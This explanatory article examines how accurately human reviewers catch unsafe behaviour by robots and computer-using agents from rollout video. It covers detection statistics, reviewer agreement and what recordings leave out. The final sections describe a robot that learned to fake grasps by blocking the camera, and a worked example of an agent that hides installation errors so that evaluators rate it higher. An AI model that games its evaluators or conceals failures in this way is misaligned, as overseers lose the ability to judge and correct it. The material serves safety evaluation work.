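# How reliably human reviewers detect unsafe agent behavior from rollout video

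## What rollout video is used for, and how a reviewer's reliability is measured

People who build robots and computer-using AI agents often judge whether an agent behaved safely by watching a recording of a *rollout*, which is one complete run of the agent on a task. The reviewer labels the rollout safe or unsafe. The reliability of that label depends on how often reviewers catch real violations and how often they mark safe behavior as unsafe. Both rates are hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which rollouts were unsafe, and developers usually need reviewers to find that out.

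### What a rollout contains

For a robot, a rollout is camera footage plus a log. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a system for managing robot training data, lists camera frames, the robot's movements and internal state, signals from its tools, timing data and any operator intervention. The number of cameras varies. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) filmed a table-clearing robot with three synchronized cameras, two at a distance and one on the wrist, in runs of at most 20 seconds.

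A computer-using agent is software that operates a computer or phone as a person would, by clicking and typing. Its rollout is often a series of still images. *OSReward* (2026) defines a rollout as an instruction followed by steps, each of which pairs a screenshot with the agent's written reasoning and its action. For the benchmark in *AgentHorizon* (2026), annotators carried out the computer tasks themselves and kept both the screenshots and 166 hours of continuous screen video. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) stitched phone screenshots into a video clip with adjustable playback speed. Such a clip omits anything that appeared and vanished between two screenshots.

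### What the verdicts decide

One use of rollout video is to compare policies, the trained programs that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Tseng and colleagues compared seven policies, starting each from 36 or 37 different arrangements of the table. Trained annotators scored every object in every run on whether the robot had followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. The annotators did not know whether a clip showed the physical robot or came from a video-generating model the researchers were testing. On the physical robot, the policies' success at placing objects ranged from under 1% to about 45%. None of the three criteria concerned safety, so a robot would not lose points for knocking a bowl against a cup on the way to the bin.

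Reviewers' verdicts also decide which runs enter training data. Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded runs, so anything a reviewer overlooks in an accepted run becomes part of the example to copy. Reviewing runs is slow. In the manual workflow that *RoboLineage* used as its baseline, two trained operators took just under two minutes per rollout, or about an hour for a batch of 30, to watch each video in full, mark its phases, diagnose failures, note their reasons and compile the list of accepted runs.

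Because of that cost, developers increasingly use an AI model, called a judge, to evaluate runs, and use human verdicts to check the judge. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs of phone agents and asked nine graduate students to label them as successes or failures. Two to four students labeled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then scored 30 automatic judges against the final labels and found accuracies between 76% and 91%. If the students all made the same mistake on a run, a judge that labeled it correctly would be marked wrong.

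### Constraint violations and unsafe successes

A *constraint violation* is a breach of a stated safety rule during a rollout, whether or not the task succeeds. In an example from *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate, but the can is holding up a white bottle. When the robot takes the can, the bottle falls. The robot then puts the can on the plate, and an automatic goal check records a success. The paper calls a rollout that completes its task while breaking a safety rule an *unsafe success*.

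Their scoring marks each rollout separately for completing the task and for breaking the rule, so the overall success rate is the sum of a safe success rate and an unsafe success rate. In their simulated tests, unsafe successes outnumbered safe ones. *RealGUINoise* (2026) makes the same separation for computer agents. Its annotators had to label a run unsafe if the agent took any listed unsafe action or caused any listed unsafe consequence at any point, even if it finished the task.

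Safety is harder to judge than success because a safety rule covers the whole run. Success usually depends on how things stand at the end, so a reviewer can often check it in the last few seconds. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) writes safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of events. Its collision rule has the form "always: no collision and no bad contact". Because one violation makes the whole rollout unsafe, a reviewer who looked away for two seconds may still be right to call it unsafe, but has weaker grounds for calling it safe.

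Some rules also connect moments that are far apart in the video. One rule in Huang and colleagues' set forbids touching clean items, such as a clean bowl, after touching raw food and before sanitizing. No single frame shows that violation, so the reviewer has to remember the raw food when the agent touches the bowl.

### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

This invented example illustrates the measures. A laboratory has 1,000 one-minute rollouts in which a robot arm carries objects past a glass vase. The first rule is that neither the arm nor its load may touch the vase, and the second is that both must stay at least 5 cm away from it. Twenty rollouts break a rule, and the other 980 are safe. A contact breaks both rules but is counted only under the first. Some contacts last only 40 milliseconds, or 1/1,500 of the rollout.

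Suppose that reviewer A watches 1,000 rollouts, of which 20 contain a violation and 980 are safe. The *prevalence*, the share of reviewed rollouts that contain a violation, is 2%. If A flags 14 of the 20 violations and misses six, A's *hit rate*, the share of violations that a reviewer flags, is 70%. If A also flags 98 of the safe rollouts, A's *false alarm rate*, the share of safe rollouts that a reviewer flags, is 10%.

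Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these two numbers. Reviewer A gives the right verdict on 896 of the 1,000 rollouts, or 89.6%. A reviewer who marked every rollout safe would be 98% accurate but have a hit rate of zero.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence. Reviewer A raises 112 flags, and 14 of them, or one in eight, are correct. If half of the 1,000 rollouts had contained a violation, the same hit and false alarm rates would have produced 350 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so seven in eight would have been correct.

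### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer with a 70% hit rate may be good at telling violations from safe runs but hesitant to flag them, or bad at telling them apart but quick to flag. Signal detection theory, a framework from the experimental study of perception, provides separate measures of a reviewer's ability to tell them apart and tendency to flag.

In signal detection theory, every rollout gives the reviewer some evidence of a violation, such as a trembling vase or a gap that looks narrow. Safe rollouts do too, since a shadow can look like a touch. Violations give stronger evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define *sensitivity* as the distance between the two averages. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer is ready to say "unsafe".

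Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set out the standard formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that proportion of the curve below it. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. A positive c means reluctance to say "unsafe", and a negative c means readiness. The formulas assume that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, which is a convenience and may not hold for any particular set of videos.

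Here is reviewer A beside two others who judge the same 1,000 rollouts:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Violations caught (of 20) | Safe rollouts flagged (of 980) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 18 | 294 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 14 | 294 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Reviewer B catches four more violations than A but is no better at telling violations from safe rollouts. B flags rollouts on weaker evidence, which also produces 196 more false alarms. C has the same hit rate as A but much lower sensitivity. A test containing only violations would score A and C equally, so any test of reviewers needs to include safe rollouts too.

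A reviewer's hit rate can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the criterion has become stricter, and the two causes call for different remedies. As Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. If false alarms were already close to zero, they have little room to fall, so the two causes become hard to tell apart. Experimenters have shifted people's criteria by changing the instructions, the rewards or the prevalence of targets. None of these changes would help a reviewer whose footage does not show the contact, and urging that reviewer to flag more would mostly add false alarms.

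Experiments on inattentional blindness give direct evidence that people hold back when asked what they noticed. Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a visible but unexpected object while busy with another task. Nartker and colleagues studied it in five online experiments with 25,000 participants in total. In one experiment, 71% of the people shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something unusual, as did 7.2% of those shown nothing extra. These rates give a criterion of 0.45, a clear bias toward answering "no". In another experiment, an unexpected red line appeared to the left or right while participants judged the arms of a cross. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% still picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them seem to have perceived more than they reported.

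These volunteers were untrained, faced a single surprise each and had no written rule to apply, so the percentages do not carry over to professional reviewers of robot footage, but the mechanism plausibly does. A reviewer who partly saw a touch and is reluctant to be wrong may answer "safe", and that miss is recorded the same way as one where the reviewer saw nothing.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

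Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which rollouts contain a violation. The *reference label* is the verdict treated as true when scoring reviewers, and it can come from sensors, a simulator or a panel of experts.

Luo and colleagues label runs with a scoring program that gets the exact position of every object and the force of every contact from their simulator. They also had people judge rendered videos of the same runs, but did not treat the human verdicts as an error-free reference, because brief contacts and small clearance breaches may be hard to see. The program's labels also depend on choices, since a contact counts only if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and persists for several frames.

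When no instrument records whether a violation occurred, researchers often report *agreement*, which is how often two reviewers give the same verdict, sometimes as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement is easy to measure, but high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. Suppose that in six of the laboratory's rollouts the arm blocks the camera's view of the vase at the moment of contact, and both reviewers wrongly judge all six safe. If their other verdicts also match, their agreement is 100%, whether they caught all of the remaining 14 violations or none.

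Low prevalence flatters the figure further. Reviewer A and the person who never opened a file would agree on 888 of the 1,000 rollouts.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The students who labeled phone-agent runs for Wang and colleagues agreed in 88.4% of pairwise comparisons and disagreed in the other 11.6%, so their individual labels, before discussion, were wrong at least about 6% of the time on average. Agreement figures can't set an upper limit on the error rate, because they don't reveal mistakes that both people made.

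Reviewers who work separately can still make the same errors, because they watch the same footage. *LPS-Bench* (2026) checked an automatic safety evaluator against two annotators, who independently judged 216 records of agents' actions. The researchers used the 210 verdicts on which the two agreed as the reference and left out the other six records. Any error the annotators shared therefore became part of the reference, and the omitted records were probably among the hardest. A high score on the remaining 210 shows how closely the evaluator's judgments match those of these two people.

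A panel makes a better reference when it has evidence that ordinary reviewers lack. The two experts who labeled 500 robot rollouts for *RoboLineage* had the robot's logs as well as the raw video. In the vase example, a force reading from the arm's wrist might reveal a contact that additional viewers of the same video could not see because the arm blocked the camera's view.

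## What studies of agent rollouts show about reviewers' accuracy

Few studies of agent rollouts compare human verdicts with a separate record of what happened. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for SafeStage, their set of simulated robot tasks, and their results suggest that reviewers can catch about 96% of violations under favorable conditions. Most other researchers had several reviewers judge the same runs and reported only how often the reviewers agreed.

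### Reviewers against a simulator's record

Luo and colleagues rendered 240 simulated rollouts as video, 80 from each of three groups of tasks. In the first group, the danger exists before the robot moves. For example, a smartphone and a can may be resting on the Rubik's cube that the robot has to pick up. In the second group, the danger arises during the movement, such as when the robot carries a dumbbell near a fragile pair of glasses. In the third group, the danger comes from how the robot leaves things. An orange dropped from too high above a plate, for instance, may bounce or roll away.

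Reviewers watched each video with the task's safety requirement in front of them and labeled the rollout safe or unsafe. They could not see the scoring program's result, which was based on the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts.

The paper scores the program's verdicts against the reviewers' because the study was meant to check the program. Reviewers agreed with 95.81% of the program's unsafe verdicts, and the program flagged 98.77% of the rollouts that the reviewers called unsafe. The same figures give the reviewers' accuracy if the simulator's record is used as the reference label instead. Only one set of whole numbers fits all the published percentages: the program flagged 167 rollouts, the reviewers flagged 162, and both flagged 160. The counts in this table were calculated from those percentages and do not appear in the paper.

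| Group of tasks | Violations in the simulator's record | Violations reviewers missed | Safe rollouts in the record | Safe rollouts reviewers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present at the start | 75 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Danger during the movement | 57 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Danger in the final state | 35 | 2 | 45 | 1 |
| All | 167 | 7 | 73 | 2 |

The reviewers caught 160 of 167 violations, a hit rate of 95.8%. They wrongly flagged 2 of 73 safe rollouts, a false alarm rate of 2.7%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.65, twice that of the hypothetical reviewer A, and a nearly neutral criterion of about 0.10.

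These rates are based on nine errors in total, so the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The false alarm rate is especially uncertain because it is based on only two errors. A standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from under 1% to over 9%, and the interval for the miss rate runs from 2% to 8%. The first group hardly tests for false alarms because only five of its 80 rollouts were safe, so a reviewer who flagged every video would have been right 75 times.

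The program may also have made some of the nine errors. Its verdicts depend on thresholds for distance, tilt and movement, and a reviewer may have been reasonable in judging that a bottle stood securely enough on a shelf.

### Why ordinary review is likely to be harder

If the laboratory's reviewers performed this well on 1,000 rollouts with 20 violations, they would catch about 19 of the 20 and raise about 27 false alarms. About four in ten of their flags would be correct, compared with 160 out of 162 in SafeStage, only because violations are rarer in this example. The false alarm rate is uncertain, so the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 7 to 93.

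That would still be a good result, because someone could rewatch all 46 flagged rollouts in under an hour and discard most of the false alarms. But there are several reasons to expect ordinary reviewers to do worse.

The robot policies broke a safety rule in about 70% of the SafeStage videos. Luo and colleagues had designed every task so that at least one direct way of completing it was unsafe. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, but reviewers who find violations this often have good reason to keep looking.

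The reviewers also knew which rule to check. A person who has just read that the dumbbell must stay clear of the glasses will watch the gap between them, but in ordinary review that person may have to check ten rules on a table full of objects. The scoring program checked only one safety condition per task, so if the robot also bumped into something that the condition did not cover, overlooking the bump did not lower a reviewer's score.

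The program also requires a contact to last several frames before counting it. A reviewer who overlooks a shorter touch and answers "safe" therefore matches the reference label, so the study cannot show how many such touches reviewers would catch. Whether the 40-millisecond contacts in the vase example would count depends on how long a frame lasts. The simulator computes the physics 120 times a second, and the robot receives commands 15 times a second. A 40-millisecond contact spans almost five physics steps but less than one command step.

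That rule removes the briefest contacts from the test. Small clearance violations remain, and Luo and colleagues warn that these may also be hard to see. The published figures do not separate clearance violations from collisions, so the three misses in the second group could be either.

Many of the violations also had visible consequences, such as a collapsed stack, a fallen bottle or an orange that rolled off a plate, so a reviewer who missed the violation could still infer it from the result. The simulation kept running for five seconds after the robot reached its goal, with the robot held still, which gave unstable objects time to fall. When a robot arm passes 3 cm from a vase and the rule requires 5 cm, there is no visible result from which to infer the violation.

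The 96% is therefore best treated as close to an upper limit for a single reviewer, and only for violations that the video shows clearly. Suppose six of the laboratory's 20 violations are touches that nobody could see in the footage. A reviewer who caught 96% of the other 14 would find about 13 violations, an overall hit rate of 67%.

### Watching an agent without knowing what to look for

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which viewers had no rule to check. It covers dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate or deceive the user, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. An agent that buys the right product but leaves the box ticked has achieved something close to an unsafe success.

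The researchers built 16 websites, each with a single task and a single dark pattern. Each of 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, attempting the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the task. The researchers treated continuing as approval and skipping as an objection. They did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

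Averaged over the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when watching the agent. The rate rose on ten tasks, fell on two and was 100% in both conditions on the other four. The paper includes those four when it describes an improvement on 14 of the 16 tasks. About 11 people contributed to each rate, so one person's choice could move it by about nine percentage points.

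The 85% probably overstates what viewers caught, because the agent avoided many of the patterns without help. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of them and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With people watching, avoidance was above 90% on each of those 11. These are the rates for the remaining five:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
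|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but is optional | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Viewers averaged 54% on these five cases. If the recorded runs went the same way as the earlier test, the results in these cases depended most on the viewer's own judgment, and viewers avoided the manipulation only about half the time.

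Participants noticed dark patterns even less often than they avoided them. When asked after each task whether they had been aware of a dark pattern, they answered "no" in 66% of cases after watching the agent and in 59% after working alone. Every website contained a dark pattern, so viewers reported noticing one at most 34% of the time.

The researchers attribute the gap to how people supervised. Participants often skipped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping the task avoided the manipulation whether or not the participant had identified it. The study included no safe runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and participants might have skipped harmless runs just as readily.

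In interviews, four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Two others inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

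Following the agent's actions, though a natural way to watch a recording, works poorly for spotting harm that results from doing nothing. When an agent fails to untick a box that it should have, no click draws the reviewer's attention to it. The same applies to a robot that should have moved a bottle to safety before lifting the can underneath it.

Participants also often accepted registration that looked compulsory as normal because they were used to it from other websites. A reviewer who would have registered without thinking about it is unlikely to object when an agent does so, unless a written rule prohibits the agent from giving out personal data unnecessarily.

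Viewers noticed at most 34% of dark patterns, while SafeStage's reviewers caught 96% of violations. Naming the rule for reviewers plausibly explains part of this difference, and a developer can easily do it. It can't explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different tasks and measured detection differently.

### What agreement figures add

Researchers can still count disagreements between reviewers when they have no independent record of what happened. Three of the available studies asked people to judge safety or misbehavior. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, examined single decisions by phone agents at risky moments, such as a screen that asks for payment. Two people who worked in product operations at internet companies labeled each proposed action as safe, unsafe or failing to do anything useful. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026),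 in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, asked three annotators whether each step of a computer agent's run served the user's task or strayed from it in one of three ways. The annotators for *LPS-Bench* used written safety criteria for each case to judge records of agents that worked by calling software tools.

None of those three studies tested people watching video. The students who labeled phone-agent runs for Wang and colleagues did have video playback, individual screenshots, and the agent's actions and written reasoning, but they judged whether the agent succeeded rather than whether it acted safely.

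| Study | What people judged | Material | Amount | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Success of phone tasks | Video playback, screenshots, actions, reasoning | 931 runs | 88.4% of pairwise comparisons |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues | Safety of a phone agent's next action | Screenshot, instruction, history | 158 representative actions | 86.1%, kappa 0.78 |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues | The same | The same | 40 borderline actions | 85.0%, kappa 0.75 |
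| *LPS-Bench* | Safety throughout a run | Records of tool calls | 216 runs | 97.2% |
| Ning and colleagues | Whether each step served the task | Computer-agent runs, step by step | 2,264 steps | Kappa 0.84 |

The two phone experts disagreed on 28 of 198 actions, so their average error rate was at least 7%. They agreed almost as often on the borderline actions as on the representative ones, but with only 40 borderline actions this comparison is uncertain, and the confidence interval for kappa on that set runs from 0.57 to 0.91.

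The third label, for moments when the agent takes neither the safe nor the unsafe action, is worth copying. In the main test of eight phone agents, AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action at 9.5% of the risky moments and the safe action at 19%. At the other 71.5% it did neither, for example because it tapped somewhere irrelevant. A reviewer who could answer only "safe" or "unsafe" would have to call those moments safe, and the agent would appear cautious. A robot arm that gets stuck before it reaches a glass vase poses the same problem. The reviewer is right that it broke no rule, but the run provides little evidence about how the robot behaves near glass.

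The two highest figures in the table come from material that was easier to judge than ordinary video. In the *LPS-Bench* records, the command an agent uses to delete a file appears as text, so nothing blocks the annotator's view of it and they can study it for as long as they want.

Ning and colleagues' kappa of 0.84 covers only the steps left after an experienced annotator had removed uninformative ones, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. The removed steps may have been hard to classify, and a reviewer of an unedited recording has to watch them. The researchers also kept runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded, and they created others by inserting an unwanted action, such as deleting a file, into a normal run. As a result, 44% of the steps strayed from the user's task.

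Because the researchers know where they inserted each action, they could also check the annotators' labels against those locations to measure a hit rate as well as agreement. The same approach would work for video if someone deliberately drove a robot into a glass vase in a known set of clips.

### Agreeing on when a violation happened

Reviewers who agree that a rollout is dangerous may still disagree about when the danger arose. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 videos of household robots in hazardous situations, some from a physics simulator and some from a video-generating model. Two annotators classified each hazard and marked the times of its main stages. In 238 of the 438 videos, they disagreed on a category or their times differed by more than a set tolerance, and the researchers had those videos annotated again.

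Before that second round, the two annotators' times differed by an average of 0.8 seconds for the point at which harm became highly likely, 1.1 seconds for the moment the robot first moved toward danger, and 1.9 seconds for the impact itself. The instructions may partly explain the larger difference for impact. If a latent hazard had not caused an accident by the end of the video, annotators entered the last frame as the time of impact, so two people who disagreed about whether an accident had happened yet could give times several seconds apart.

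Every video in the set showed a hazard, and the annotators' job was to describe it, so these figures can't show how often reviewers notice hazards. They do show how precisely a reviewer's timestamp locates an event. A difference of 1.9 seconds is almost 50 times as long as a 40-millisecond touch, so anyone using a reviewer's note to find the contact in a robot's force log should search several seconds on either side of the timestamp.

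### Judging how an agent did a task

A safety verdict depends on how an agent did its task, and reviewers seem to agree less about that than about whether the task succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on both for the same 106 runs of a web agent. At least two outside annotators judged each run, after practicing on 10 runs with known answers. They judged the outcome by whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and the process by how well it had carried out each part of the task, without blaming it for obstacles it could not control. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page fails on outcome and may still get full marks for process.

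Annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and about the process of 29. Kappa was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process, or 0.36 when the researchers derived the process verdict from the annotators' detailed scores. The disagreements imply that individual outcome verdicts were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. For process, the minimum is 14% if each run has one correct verdict, which is less certain than it is for outcome.

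Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is more subjective. The difference between 22 and 29 disagreements is small enough that chance may explain some of it. Process in this sense is also broader than safety, and judging how well an agent did a task leaves more to opinion than judging whether it bought anything without permission. Their scoring does cover some actions that a safety rule might forbid. In one run, the user had asked only for a comparison of shipping options, but the agent also added the product to the cart.

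The second half of the experiment gives some idea of what the annotators had overlooked. After recording their own verdicts, they saw an AI model's verdict and reasoning on the same run. They then changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

In one of several cases an annotator described, an agent had listed the services available at some UPS locations. The annotator accepted the list because it sounded like what UPS normally offers, then went back to the screenshots and found that none showed those services. In another case, the agent had applied all the right search filters for a used Porsche but failed to choose the cheapest car, although the results showed a cheaper one. The annotator had given credit because the method looked sound.

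Both errors are too lenient toward a run that looks competent, and a safety reviewer could make the same mistake with a robot that moves smoothly. If all 31 changes were corrections, about 15% of the original verdicts were passes for runs that had failed. But some annotators may have deferred to the AI model, and the experiment had no independent record to distinguish correction from deference.

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-examine 30 web-agent runs that human annotators had labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection. The expert judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose a phone screenshot. The expert applied different guidelines from the original annotators, which may explain some of the eight disagreements. AgentRewardBench's annotators had agreed with each other 89.3% of the time.

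## Deciding which violations a camera can show

If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a contact, even a careful reviewer can't see it. A review should therefore begin, before anyone watches a video, by checking whether the planned recording can show a breach of each safety rule. Some breaches will be visible, others will be visible only from certain camera positions, and a few, such as exceeding a temperature limit, require an instrument other than an ordinary camera.

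One way to test whether a camera can show a violation is to stage it. Someone drives the robot through the mildest violation that would still matter, then through a run that only just complies, and records both. A colleague who knows which is which compares the recordings frame by frame. If even they can't point to a difference, reviewers won't find one either, and checking the rule will require another camera view or a sensor.

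Reviewers also need a way to report that a video doesn't show enough to judge. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labeled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether each camera view was sufficient to judge the task. They then tested 27 automatic evaluators, none of which signaled when the decisive view was missing. Human reviewers who can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" can't signal it either, so the review form should include "cannot tell from this view".

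### What footage of a robot shows

*Contact.* If a camera one meter from the vase records a strip 115 cm wide with 1,280 pixels, a 1 mm gap spans about one pixel, which is less than the blur at the edge of a moving arm. Reviewers therefore mostly have to infer a touch from its effect, such as the vase rocking or sliding. A touch that moves nothing may register only on a force sensor.

*Clearance in depth.* A camera flattens the scene, so a gap looks narrower the more closely it lines up with the camera's line of sight. Ignoring perspective,

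apparent gap = real gap × sin θ

where θ is the angle between the gap and the line of sight. A 3 cm gap at 90° and a 6 cm gap at 30° both look 3 cm wide, although only the 3 cm gap breaks the 5 cm rule. At 0° the arm seems to touch the vase however far in front of it the arm is. An overhead camera shows every horizontal gap at full width, but a side camera has to cover the moments when the arm passes above the vase. A depth camera, or the robot's position log combined with the vase's known location, gives the distance in centimeters.

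Video shows force only when something bends or moves. SafeStage (Luo et al.) uses a 0.1-newton threshold for contacts, which is roughly the weight of two sheets of printer paper, and nobody could see that much force on rigid glass. Checking a force limit requires a force sensor, usually in the robot's wrist.

On video, a hot plate looks the same as a cold one until something steams or melts. A thermal camera or temperature probe would show the violation earlier.

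Reviewers can see that an arm is moving fast, but it is difficult to judge by eye whether it exceeds a numerical speed limit. At 30 frames per second, an arm moving at 25 cm per second advances about 8 mm per frame, and one moving at 30 cm per second advances 10 mm. Someone could measure the difference with distance marks in the picture and accurate frame times, provided the arm moves across the view and not toward the camera. The robot's joint log gives the speed directly.

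Reviewers can easily see entry into a forbidden zone if the video shows the boundary, either as tape on the table or as a line drawn over the overhead footage. If the zone has a height limit, they also need a side view.

*Instability after the task ends.* The recording has to continue after the task ends. SafeStage allowed five extra seconds, but even that could be too few for a bottle on a slowly sagging box. A fixed camera has to keep the objects in view because a wrist camera turns away with the arm. A photograph taken some minutes later would show slow failures.

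### What a screen recording leaves out

A computer's state can change without its screen changing. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) separates the visible interface from the hidden state of applications, saved files and running processes. Hidden state includes the clipboard and unsaved edits. A saved document may differ on screen from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar.

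Background changes are especially hard to review. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent changed file permissions, but the screenshots did not show which files were affected. An automatic checker that queried the computer found that every user could now read hidden databases of credentials. To judge such a run, a reviewer needs a comparison of files and permissions before and after it, and a log of processes and network connections.

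Other evidence isn't visible in the window. *StateAct* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays the same total whether it contains a formula or a typed number, and relevant rows may be hidden or off-screen. Recording the whole desktop doesn't solve this, because the agent may be working in a background tab. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes an agent inspecting a product page this way while a desktop screenshot could show an unrelated login page. The recorder should capture the tab or window the agent is using and keep a copy of every file the agent changes.

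A video that shows an agent's action may not show its result. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) explains that when an agent exports a document, the recorded action shows that the agent attempted the export, a file check shows whether the output exists, and opening the file shows what it contains. A safety reviewer who sees an agent export customer records would need to see the file's contents to know whether they include private data.

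Some states appear and vanish between screenshots. Pillai and colleagues point out that several events may occur in that interval, some of them unrelated to the agent's last action. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an agent was told only to add recipients to an email, but it clicked "Send". The checker confirmed this from a "Sending" message on the live screen. Such a message may disappear before the next screenshot, but the mail server's log would still record the email.

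A recording can also show a breach that no single screen reveals. In an example from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an agent books a spa session for a client. One page lists the tub at 40 °C, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones. When two annotators judged the complete facts for a sample of 36 rules, neither would have carried out any of the harmful tasks as asked. The recording therefore has to include both pages, and the reviewer has to connect them. The researchers scored the agents from the server's log of confirmed bookings.

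AI checkers that can inspect the computer do not always judge safety better than those that see only screenshots. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds on tasks built around unsafe outcomes. The screenshot-only checker matched the safety labels 70% of the time, while checkers with access to the computer but no task-specific checklist matched them 39% to 53% of the time. Their own system, which writes such a checklist before it inspects anything, reached 76%. The checkers with access judged fresh runs, not the same ones, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that a checklist matters as much as the extra evidence.

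### The grasp that was an illusion

A robot can learn to exploit a poor camera angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watched two short clips of an agent and chose the one closer to the goal. The system used many such choices to build a model of what the person wanted, and the agent trained to score well on that model. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

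In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. In the formula above, the gap between the manipulator and the object had no apparent width because it lay along the line of sight. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and reported that this fixed the problem.

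The robot could learn to hover in front of the object without any concept of the evaluator, because people preferred clips that looked like grasping, and hovering there looked like grasping. In an ordinary review, a blocked view causes reviewers to miss a few violations, but training on their verdicts can make the behavior they missed more common.

### Training on verdicts from an incomplete view

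Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this happens. They compare the true value of a policy's runs with the value an evaluator would assign after seeing only part of each run. The *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the assigned value is too high, counting runs that aren't overestimated as zero. The *underestimation error* is the same average for values that are too low.

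Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator and increases the overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the underestimation error but is actually worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

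The model assumes that an evaluator who sees a recording assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it, then averages the sequences' values, weighted by those probabilities. Given two recordings with averages V₁ and V₂, the evaluator prefers the first with probability σ(β(V₁ − V₂)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. The evaluator does not know the agent's policy, and the probabilities assigned to the sequences can be badly wrong. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, even without watching the recordings.

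In the paper's worked case, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages. If it does, a failure subtracts one more point but does not appear in the log, which is all the evaluator reads.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there (true value 1) or concealed a failure (true value −5), and so values the run at −2.

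| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but training on the evaluator's preferences favors discarding them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the discarding policy by 1.5 points. If the evaluator thought a concealed failure was more than five-sixths likely, logging would look better and training would favor it.

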